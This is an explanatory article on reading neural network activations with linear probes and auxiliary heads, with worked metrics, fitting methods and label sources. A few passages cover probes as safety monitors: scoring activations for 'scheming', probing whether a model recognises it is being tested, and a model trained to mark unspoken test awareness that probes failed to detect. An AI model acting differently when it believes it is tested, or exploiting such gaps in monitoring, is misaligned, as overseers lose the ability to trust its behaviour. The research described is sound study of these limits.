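# Reading neural network activations with linear probes and auxiliary output heads

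## Activations and the ways of reading them

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the millions or billions of numerical weights in that arithmetic until the outputs are good enough. The intermediate results, called activations, are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Researchers want to read them because they can carry information that never appears in the output. A linear probe is a small classifier that someone fits to activations after the network has finished training. An auxiliary output head is an extra output that learns together with the network. Both reduce the activations to something a person can use, usually a single score, and most of the difficulty is in judging what one can conclude from that score.

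### One sentence inside a transformer

Before a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. The splits can fall in odd places. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) mentions a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The input "The baseball bat broke." might yield five tokens, the four words and the full stop, with token positions one to five. The network looks up a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, for each token, and from then on it works on the five vectors in parallel.

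A layer is one round of processing that updates all five vectors. Its attention block moves information between positions, and its feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector for "bat" starts out the same whether the text is about cricket or caves. Attention brings in information from "baseball", and the vector may then lose any information about animals. In most language models information only travels forwards, so the vector at position three can contain information from "baseball" but not from "broke". For the same reason, a readout attached at "bat" in "The bat hit the ball" gets no information from "ball".

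An activation is the vector that a network produces at one layer for one token. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A five-token sentence therefore produces 160 activations, or 655,360 numbers.

The two blocks in a layer do not replace the vector. Each computes something and adds it to what was already there. Write x for the vector at one position as it enters a layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying language models from the inside, gives the update in two steps, here in simplified notation:

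x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The attention term also depends on the vectors at earlier positions. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After layer 12 it consists of the original token vector plus 24 additions, two per layer. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so the residual stream is a convenient place to attach a readout. The network also produces its ordinary output from the stream, using a final linear layer that takes the last vector and returns a score for every possible next token.

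### Three readouts of the same activation

A readout is a function from activations to a number, a category or a piece of text. The definition doesn't specify who or what computes the function. Suppose someone wants to know whether the word "bat" in a sentence refers to a piece of sports equipment, and takes the activation at the final full stop, after layer 12. At that position, attention could draw on the whole sentence.

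A linear probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples after the network has been trained, without changing the network. Probing came from neuroscience, where researchers in the early 2000s began training classifiers to decode brain scans, for instance to work out what a person was looking at (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, *Probing artificial neural networks*, 2021). Several groups applied the idea to artificial networks around 2016, including Alain and Bengio, whose *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

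An auxiliary head can do exactly the same multiplication and addition as a linear probe, but it learns its weights during the network's own training. Its errors also change the trunk, the main body of the network that produces the activations, so training adjusts the activations to suit the head.

The remaining readout is a team of people who stop the network, study the 4,096 numbers for as long as they like and write down a score from 0 to 10. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this comparison in February 2026 in an argument about what happens when developers train a network on a readout's score. In his version, the team spends a week on every activation state and scores it for "scheming", roughly the covert pursuit of aims that the developers would not want. Byrnes did not offer this as a practical proposal. The comparison is useful because it treats the human score as a measurement,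 like the probe's score. The human score can be wrong for its own reasons, so it should not be assumed to be the truth when judging the probe.

In practice, reviewers mostly read the text that went into the network or came out of it, and seldom look at raw activations. Comparing reviewers with a probe therefore often also means comparing two different kinds of input.

### Validity, reliability and cost

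Suppose the probe returns 0.9 for the broken baseball bat. The score is valid if it measures what the probe's maker says it measures, and reliable if repeating the measurement would give the same result. A third consideration, the resources a readout requires, often determines which readout people use.

Validity is the hardest to establish. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) states that a test for sycophancy should not merely measure politeness. Similarly, the bat probe might respond to sporting vocabulary in general. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses simple arithmetic to show how such a fault can go undetected. Let T be 1 when the bat is sports equipment and 0 when it is an animal, and let N be 1 when the sentence mentions a field and 0 otherwise. Suppose one readout returns T and another returns T + 0.5N. The second returns 1 or 1.5 for every sports bat and 0 or 0.5 for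 every animal, so both readouts separate the two groups perfectly, and accuracy on T cannot distinguish them. But only the second changes when a mention of a field is added and the kind of bat stays the same, so a tester has to think of N and vary it to find the fault.

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with brain scans. Classifiers can tell which way a striped pattern was tilted from a scan of the viewer's primary visual cortex. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) points out that this should be surprising, because each measured cube of tissue is typically more than two millimetres on a side, too large to resolve the columns of cells that code for orientation. There were at least three competing explanations of what the classifiers were detecting.

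*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on language models as judges, treats systematic errors as a problem of validity and random errors as a problem of reliability. Reliability is tested by repeating a measurement, and what counts as a repeat depends on the readout. A trained probe returns the same number each time it is applied to the same activation, so that repeat is uninformative. It is more informative to fit the probe again with other examples or another random seed, and *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (2025) warns that reported accuracy can then fluctuate sharply. When the measurement comes from people, researchers can ask a second person, or ask the same person again a month later. They rarely do the latter, which is called test-retest reliability. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of 56 papers that reported it, out of more than 80,000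 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

One reading by the probe takes 4,096 multiplications and some addition, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the network. Byrnes's team needs a week per reading. A language model runs once for each token it writes, so the team would need nearly ten years to read a 500-token answer. But someone had to label the probe's training examples before it could be used, so the difference in total effort is smaller than the difference in time per reading.

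### Ten sentences worked by hand

The table below has ten sentences that mention a bat. The label is 1 if the writer meant sports equipment and 0 if the writer meant the animal. The probe's score runs from 0 to 1. Two reviewers also answered yes or no to the question "Is it a sports bat?" The sentences, labels and scores are made up. The reviewers' answers follow a pattern of ratings in Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*.

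| | Sentence | Label | Probe score | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He lost the bat in the dark. | 1 | 0.8 | no | yes |
| 2 | She swung the bat and missed. | 1 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 3 | The old bat hung in the garage. | 1 | 0.6 | no | yes |
| 4 | The bat hung from a beam. | 0 | 0.4 | no | no |
| 5 | The bat ate a moth. | 0 | 0.1 | no | no |
| 6 | The bat flew across the pitch. | 0 | 0.7 | no | yes |
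| 7 | The bat slept until dusk. | 0 | 0.1 | no | no |
| 8 | The bat had thin wings. | 0 | 0.1 | no | no |
| 9 | They brought the bat out at dusk. | 1 | 0.3 | yes | no |
| 10 | The bat is a mammal. | 0 | 0.0 | no | no |

**Error rates.** Turning scores into decisions requires a threshold. At 0.5, the probe labels sentences 1, 2, 3 and 6 positive. Sentence 6 is actually one of the six negatives, so the false positive rate is 1/6, or 17%. The probe misses sentence 9, one of the four positives, so the false negative rate is 1/4, or 25%. People often misread the false positive rate as the share of positive labels that are wrong, which here is one in four. Medical papers tend to report the complements of these error rates. Sensitivity (75% here) is the share of positives found, and specificity (83%) is the share of negatives labeled negative.

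Both rates change with the threshold. At 0.25 the probe finds all four sports bats but wrongly flags two animals, a false positive rate of 33%. At 0.75 it has no false positives but misses half the sports bats. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models* (Okyere and Nyanney, 2026), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, chooses the threshold using Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Here the index is 0.67, 0.58 and 0.50 at thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so by this measure 0.25 is the best of the three. But the index gives the two error rates equal weight, and someone looking for tumours may well want to weight them differently.

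**AUROC.** The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, with a tie counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. The four positives and six negatives form 24 pairs. Sentences 1 and 2 score above all six negatives, sentence 3 scores above all but sentence 6, and sentence 9 scores above all but sentences 4 and 6. The positive therefore scores higher in 6 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

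**Calibration.** A readout is well calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about three quarters of the sentences scoring around 0.75 are positive. The four sentences scoring above 0.5 average 0.75, and three of them are about sports bats. The other six average 0.17, and one of them is about a sports bat. This is good calibration, although ten examples would be far too few to establish it for a real probe. The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probabilities as the average squared gap between score and label, so lower is better. It is 0.138 here, compared with 0.24 for answering 0.4, the overall share of positives, every time.

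A high AUROC is evidence only of good ranking. Halving every score in the table keeps the order the same, so the AUROC is still 0.875. But the top four sentences then average 0.375, half of what they should, and the probe flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

Readouts that predict a quantity, such as a date or a distance, need another measure, usually R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average. Garg (2026) cautions in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw R² of 0.6 has no fixed meaning, because simple facts about the input might predict the target that well without the network.

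**Krippendorff's alpha.** The two reviewers agree on six sentences out of ten, which sounds tolerable. But both say "no" most of the time, and two people who mostly say "no" will often agree by luck. Alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is 4/10, or 0.4. Chance disagreement is the probability that two answers differ when drawn at random without replacement from all twenty, of which fourteen are "no" and six are "yes". That probability is 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these reviewers' 60% agreement is barely better than chance. Values below 0 point to systematic disagreement or a small sample.

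Alpha can also measure agreement between a person and a machine. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags sentences 1, 2, 3 and 6, the same ones to which reviewer B said yes, so alpha between the two is 1. Both are wrong about sentences 6 and 9, which shows that perfect agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes. A probe trained on reviewer B's answers could easily learn reviewer B's mistakes too.

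For scores from 0 to 10, the usual version of alpha weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 and a 2 against a 9 counts as 49. In a larger example of Krippendorff's, with four observers, the same ratings give an alpha of 0.743 if all mismatches count equally and 0.849 if they are weighted by squared distance, so readers need to know which version was used to interpret a reported alpha.

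## Fitting a linear probe

To replace the made-up scores in the table of bat sentences with real ones, someone has to collect sentences, label them, run the network, save its activations and find a weight for each number in an activation. Finding the weights is quick. What the probe measures depends mostly on earlier decisions, especially where the labels come from.

### From sentences to a tested probe

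Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 sentences that contain the word "bat" and labels them 1 or 0 as in the table. The researcher then divides them, perhaps into 600 for fitting, 200 for making choices along the way (the development set) and 200 held back until the end (the test set). If the same sentence appears in both the fitting data and the test set, the probe may do well on it for that reason alone. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted probes to a chess-playing network and removed repeated positions before dividing their data.

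Next, the researcher runs the network on every sentence. The network is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. (Fitting a probe while the network is still training requires a stop-gradient, which keeps the probe's errors from changing the network.) A program saves the activation at a chosen layer and token position to disk. For a property of a whole sentence, the last token is a natural choice. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which probed six language models for whether a sentence is grammatical, used the last token, generally a punctuation mark. Another option is to average the activations over several tokens.

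Saving the activations makes fitting faster because fitting goes through the examples many times, while the network only has to run once. Alain and Bengio could run ResNet-50, an image classifier, on about 100 images a second, but could read saved activations for 6,000 images a second from disk. One layer's activations for the 1,000 bat sentences take up about 8 megabytes at two bytes per number, and all 32 layers take up about 260 megabytes. By contrast, some early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, produce a few million numbers per image, so Alain and Bengio fitted each probe to a fixed random selection of 1,000 of those numbers.

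The best layer is rarely obvious in advance, so researchers often fit a probe at every layer and compare them on the development set. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) produced 480 probes this way, one for each combination of 80 layers and six datasets. Picking the probe with the highest score makes it look more accurate than it is. If all 32 bat probes were really 85% accurate and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 90% on 200 development sentences by luck. The inflation is usually smaller because neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, but it is still a good reason to keep a separate test set.

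Researchers also use the development set to choose the threshold. In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a readout that stops a language model from writing a database query when the database cannot answer the user's question. Their probe is more elaborate than a linear one, but the procedure is the same. They freeze the model, then use development data to choose one layer and set a threshold with an acceptable trade-off, for instance one that catches most unanswerable questions while keeping wrongful refusals below a limit. They then test on 300 held-out examples from each dataset. A researcher who adjusts the threshold after a disappointing test result has used the test set as a second development set, and needs new data for an unbiased test.

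### The logistic loss

The probe first computes a raw score, s = w · h + b. Here h is the activation, w holds the 4,096 weights, and b is one extra number that shifts every score equally. The sigmoid function then squeezes s into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Logistic regression looks for the w and b that give the lowest average loss over the fitting examples. For one example with label y, the loss is

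loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a sports bat, the loss is 0.11 if the probe returns 0.9 and 2.30 if it returns 0.1, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The computer can start with all weights at zero and repeatedly move them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. As Ren and colleagues note, the slope of the loss with respect to s is p − y. If the probe returns 0.6 for a sports bat, the slope is −0.4, and the update adds a small multiple of 0.4h to w, which raises the score of that sentence and of any sentence with a similar activation.

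With many loss functions, this procedure can get stuck in a false minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. The logistic loss has no false minima. Its second derivative with respect to s is p(1 − p), which is always positive, so the loss curves upwards everywhere as a function of s. Since s is a weighted sum, the loss is also convex, or bowl-shaped, as a function of the weights, and an average of convex functions is convex. Going downhill from any starting point therefore leads towards the same lowest value. Alain and Bengio saw this as an advantage of linear probes, and pointed out that a probe with several layers would lose it.

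In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some flat boundary will almost always separate 600 activations perfectly, even if the labels are random, so high accuracy on the fitting data is no evidence that a probe works. When the boundary is perfect, the loss also keeps shrinking as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights, usually a constant α times the sum of the squared weights. This penalty is also convex, and it leaves exactly one best w. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* tunes α on a development set. McGrath and colleagues, with 16,384 numbers per layer, instead penalised the absolute sizes of the weights, which drives most of them to zero.

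### Three directions

Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the raw score measures how far along it an activation lies. Logistic regression has to search for its direction. Two other methods calculate one from averages. Write m1 for the average activation of the positives and m0 for that of the negatives:

difference of means: w = m1 − m0

linear discriminant analysis: w = inverse(S)(m1 − m0)

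S is the covariance matrix. It records how much each number in the activation varies within a class, and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together.

An example with only two numbers per activation, x1 and x2, shows what the covariance matrix changes. Suppose sports bats average (1, 0) and animal bats average (−1, 0). Both classes are equally common and normally distributed. Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so x2 tends to be high when x1 is high. On its own, x2 is useless for telling the bats apart, because it has the same distribution in both classes.

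The difference of means is (2, 0), which gives x2 no weight. For sports bats, x1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and 84% of them fall above the threshold of 0. By symmetry, 84% of animals fall below it.

The discriminant is (5.56, −4.44). Only the ratio of the weights matters for the decision, so we can use x1 − 0.8·x2 as the score. The subtraction leaves the class averages at 1 and −1, but it removes the part of the scatter in x1 that x2 can predict, which reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. The averages now lie 1.67 standard deviations from the threshold, and accuracy rises to 95%. For example, difference of means classifies a sports bat at (−0.5, −1.5) as an animal because x1 is negative. But the very low x2 suggests that x1 is low by chance, and the corrected score is −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7, which correctly classifies it as a sports bat.

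| Method | How it finds w | Direction in the example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | subtracts the class averages | (2, 0) | 84% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | corrects the difference for covariance | (5.56, −4.44) | 95% |
| Logistic regression | minimises the logistic loss | approaches (5.56, −4.44) with enough data | 95% |

Logistic regression gives the same result here because the scatter is normal and has the same shape in both classes. With real activations, all three usually differ. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) adds a linear support vector machine, which replaces the logistic loss with one that rewards a wide margin between the classes.

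*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared the three directions on activations from conflicts between instructions, labeled by the outcome of the conflict. Difference of means reached 81% balanced accuracy (the average of the two classes' accuracies), logistic regression 92% and the discriminant 97%, each at its best layer. As in the example, correcting for covariance helped a lot.

However, the correction requires inverting S, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for Llama-3-8B. With only 600 sentences, S has no inverse unless the researcher adds a small constant along its diagonal, as *How Language Models Choose Sides* does. The discriminant also relies on the covariance staying the same in new data. If x1 and x2 were uncorrelated there, the direction (5.56, −4.44) would be only 78% accurate, while the difference of means would still be 84% accurate. Something similar may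 explain a result in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which trained probes for medical question answering on textbook-style text and tested them on other styles of writing. Logistic regression and difference of means performed similarly in most styles, but in the note style, difference of means did better in all four models, by 0.07 AUROC on average.

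*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which probed for whether a statement is true, also supports using the plain difference between class means. This direction classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and changing activations along it affected the model's outputs more than changing them along logistic regression's direction. So the best direction for classifying examples may not be the best one for intervening in the network.

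### Reading meaning into the weights

The discriminant gives x2 a weight of −4.44, almost as large as the weight on x1, even though x2 carries no information about bats. A large weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is informative.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned brain researchers about this mistake in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). They gave the example of a surgeon who consults a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes where in the data the signal appears. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the brain signal. The filter is (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0) because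 the brain signal appears only in the first sensor.

To convert a filter into a pattern, one multiplies it by the covariance matrix. In the bat example:

S · w = (5.56 − 0.8 × 4.44, 0.8 × 5.56 − 4.44) = (2, 0)

This is the difference of means again, because the discriminant came from multiplying that difference by the inverse of S. The x2 component is zero. Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of all the data rather than the covariance within each class, which gives (7.56, 0), a vector with the same direction but a different length.

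They also tested the conversion in simulations with 64 sensors and a known pattern, repeated on 100 datasets. Without a penalty, the weights from logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties on the absolute and squared weights raised this to 0.65 and 0.76, respectively. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three versions. The weights are still a filter rather than a pattern when a penalty sets most of them to zero, though they may look tidier. The conversion can't fix a bad probe, since any noise left in the scores will also appear in the pattern.

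Neuroscientists still use the method, for instance in *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals*. It is also worth considering for language models, because people who probe them often compare probe directions or look for the largest weights. Leask and Al Moubayed warn that linear probes can have a complicated geometry even though they seem simple. They rewrote probe directions as weighted sums of as few as 10 activations without losing performance on the task.

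### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to get labels is to ask people, but this is slow and expensive. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) use a small number of human labels to train a probe that labels many more examples. They start with up to 500 pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. They run a language model over each response, save the last token's activation from layers just past the middle, and fit a logistic probe to give preferred responses a high score. The probe then scores both responses in up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and the one with the higher score is labelled as preferred. This needs no threshold, because only the order within a pair matters. They then train a language model on the preferences in the larger dataset.

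On HH-RLHF, a standard dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, the probes agreed with the human label 57 to 62% of the time. Galatolo and Beloucif consider this close to the ceiling because human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. This somewhat overstates how close the probes are to the ceiling. If two annotators err independently and equally often, 63% agreement implies that each is right about 75% of the time, so a perfect probe could match a single annotator's labels that often.

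Still, the probes did better on this dataset than language models prompted to judge the pairs directly, which scored around 50% or slightly below at every size up to 14 billion parameters. On another dataset, Nectar, the 14-billion-parameter judge reached 90%, while a probe on a much smaller model reached 75%. A probe trained on a few hundred human labels therefore seems most useful when a capable model's judgments don't already match the preferences in question.

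A program can label examples with little human effort when a concept is precise enough to compute, as many chess concepts are. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, so it was unclear whether its activations would relate to human ideas about the game. McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many such functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more. They computed labels for positions from 100,000 randomly chosen human games. For concepts with a continuous value, they fitted each probe on 100,000 positions and kept 30,000 each for validation and testing.

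They fitted probes to every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training, along with two controls. One control predicted the concept directly from the board, to show how much the network's computation added. The other predicted random numbers, to check that the probes could not fit just anything. A probe on the tenth layer of a well-trained network could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an R² above 0.75. Many concepts began to become readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps, but others, including several about pawns, never did.

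A program's labels are consistent, but they may not match what the network computes. Stockfish's score for threats, for example, depends on how serious it judges each threat to be. If a probe predicts this score badly, AlphaZero may not represent threats, or it may represent them but weigh them differently. Examining large errors can help explain such a mismatch. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because a separate search procedure handles it, whereas AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little by itself. These errors therefore probably reflect a real difference between the two programs.

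**Contrasting prompts.** For many properties of language models, nobody can write a program that computes the labels. Instead, researchers often write pairs of prompts that differ in the property and label the activations by prompt. For example, they have contrasted "You are talking to a real user" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator" to find a direction for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The two sets of prompts may also differ in some irrelevant way, so *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* compared its probes with random directions and with simple classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens.

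Even a clean contrast between prompts labels only what the prompts state, and the model may recognise a test without being told. To get a better label, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning testing in its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations with ten linear probes. They fitted four probes on contrasting prompts and six on the original model's reasoning texts, which an LLM judge had labelled for explicit mentions of a test. They chose each probe's layer using held-out labels from the judge. None of the ten probes predicted the symbol reliably.

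Bad labels are one possible explanation. Another is that retraining may have moved the relevant directions, since Donnelly and colleagues fitted the probes to the original model and applied them to the retrained one. The symbol is also an imperfect label because it depends on how well the training worked. But a developer who wants to detect unspoken awareness in a real model has no symbol to check against, so the result is still a reason not to trust a probe just because it does well on the kind of labels used to fit it.

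**Consistency.** Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. They wanted to find out what a model "knows" even where its output is false, or where people cannot check the answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns every yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for "No", so that the answer word itself is less of a giveaway. A linear probe then assigns a probability to each statement, p₊ and p₋, and the fitting procedure minimises

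loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term is smallest when the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, as they should. The second penalizes the trivial solution of giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after adjusting for any bias towards one answer, and logistic regression with real labels gave 83.7%. In UnifiedQA, one of the models, adding a prefix full of wrong answers reduced the accuracy of direct questions from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy was 82.1% without the prefix and 83.8% with it. The loss separates answers into two groups but cannot identify which group is "true", so Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose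 the more accurate assignment.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that many properties other than knowledge can minimize the loss. For any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, both terms of the loss are exactly zero if p₊ is 1 and p₋ is 0 whenever the property holds, and the reverse whenever it does not. The proof does not show that a linear probe can always express such a solution, or that fitting would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

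One experiment added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt given to Chinchilla, a language model. The probe's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to 50%, which is chance. The probe's training loss is not convex, so the result can depend on the random starting point. From many of the 50 starting points tried, the probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

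Farquhar and colleagues conclude that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. That feature may be whether a statement is true, but the method doesn't ensure it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. This may well help with a distraction as obvious as "Banana". It is harder to see how it would separate a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character in the text when both follow the same consistency rules.

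### Why depth matters

In their early experiments, Alain and Bengio avoided the problem of labels by reusing the categories that the network had learned to predict. They measured how well a linear probe could read these categories at each layer. ResNet-50 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks and 31% after the last, with an almost perfectly steady decline in between. Ordinary training only pushes the final layer to be linearly readable, so the gradual improvement was a by-product.

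Some of the improvement in probe accuracy at deeper layers does not require training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random. A probe's success on a trained network is therefore not necessarily evidence of something the network has learned.

Probes can also reveal faults. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad network of 128 layers, too deep to train normally, and added a shortcut from the input past the first half. The network then trained, and its overall loss showed no sign of a problem. But the probes showed that the shortcut had left the first 64 layers idle, with no useful signal passing through them.

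Categories become easier for a linear probe to read with depth, even though later layers cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so anything missing from one layer is missing from all later ones, unless a connection skips that layer. This is the data processing inequality of information theory. But a linear probe can only multiply activations by weights and add the results, so what it finds depends on the form of the information as well as the amount.

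Suppose a layer holds two numbers, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly. If the next layer keeps a and b and adds a third number c, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, the label equals a + b − 2c, and a linear probe can predict it perfectly. The next layer adds no information, since a and b determine c, but it computes the nonlinear term that the probe could not compute itself.

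AlphaZero shows the same process on a larger scale. Each of its convolutions passes information only between neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to compute whether a bishop can capture something on the far side of the board. Accordingly, McGrath and colleagues found that many threat-related concepts become readable gradually across layers. But some concepts, such as the difference in piece count, are easiest to predict at an early layer and become much harder to predict later. Either the network discards the information after using it, or it keeps it in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and the probe's score alone is not enough to tell which.

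## Training an auxiliary head with the network

A linear probe can only use the activations the network already produces. If AlphaZero's later layers no longer hold the difference in piece count in a form that a linear probe can read, fitting the probe again will not help. Someone who is still training the network can instead add an auxiliary head that predicts this difference, and training then pushes the layers to keep the information readable.

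### The combined loss

Suppose a developer wants a language model to indicate, as it processes a sentence, whether a "bat" is sports equipment. The main head still predicts the next token. The developer attaches an auxiliary head to the activations after layer 12 and trains everything together on a single loss:

L = L_main + k · L_aux

L_main is the usual penalty for bad next-token predictions, L_aux could be the logistic loss of the bat probe, and k is a number that the developer chooses. At each step, the computer works backwards from the loss to find out how a small change in each weight would alter it, a procedure called backpropagation, and adjusts the weights accordingly. A weight responds only to the terms it can influence:

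| Weights | Loss terms that change them |
|---|---|
| Trunk, up to layer 12 | L_main and k · L_aux |
| Trunk, above layer 12 | L_main |
| Main head | L_main |
| Auxiliary head | k · L_aux |

*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to train simulated robot arms. The main head chooses the robot's movements, and the auxiliary head predicts the state of the scene, such as object positions and the robot's joint angles. Both losses update the image encoder that serves as the trunk, while each head learns only from its own loss.

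The weight k determines how far the trunk moves towards the auxiliary task when the two losses conflict. Suppose the trunk has a single parameter t, the main loss is (t − 1)² and the auxiliary loss is (t − 3)². The combined loss is lowest at t = (1 + 3k)/(1 + k), which is 1 when k is 0, 1.46 when k is 0.3 and 2 when k is 1. Any positive k makes the main loss worse here. But in real networks the two tasks often need similar intermediate results, so an auxiliary loss can improve the main output.

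Developers usually find k by trial and error. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) tested detectors with a main head to tell real from fake and a second head with several categories. It compared weighting the two losses equally (equivalent to k = 1) with weighting them 0.75 and 0.25 (equivalent to k = 1/3). With separate heads, the smaller k gave a higher AUROC on all four trunks, by 0.004 to 0.023.

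### Heads that developers throw away

Early auxiliary heads were mostly training aids. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier that won that year's ImageNet classification challenge. Its designers worried that the training signal would fade on its way back to the early layers. Backpropagation rescales the signal at every layer, and if each layer shrank it by a fifth, less than 1% would be left after 22 layers. The designers therefore attached two auxiliary classifiers partway up the network to give the training signal a shorter route to the early layers. Each was a small network that predicted the same 1,000 categories as the main output, and its loss had a weight of 0.3. The designers also hoped that the heads would regularise the network by discouraging it from fitting quirks of its training data. They removed both heads after training.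 Deeply supervised nets, described in *The Shallow End* (2016), had a classifier on every convolutional layer.

According to *Interflow* (2021), GoogLeNet's auxiliary heads raised its accuracy by only about 0.5%. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced the later Inception v3, compared training with and without such heads. Both versions improved at almost the same rate until they were accurate, and the version with heads pulled slightly ahead only near the end of training. Removing the lower of the two heads did no harm. If the heads worked mainly by countering a fading gradient, they should have helped early in training, and removing the lower one should have hurt accuracy. The paper argues that the heads act as regularisers instead, which fits this evidence better.

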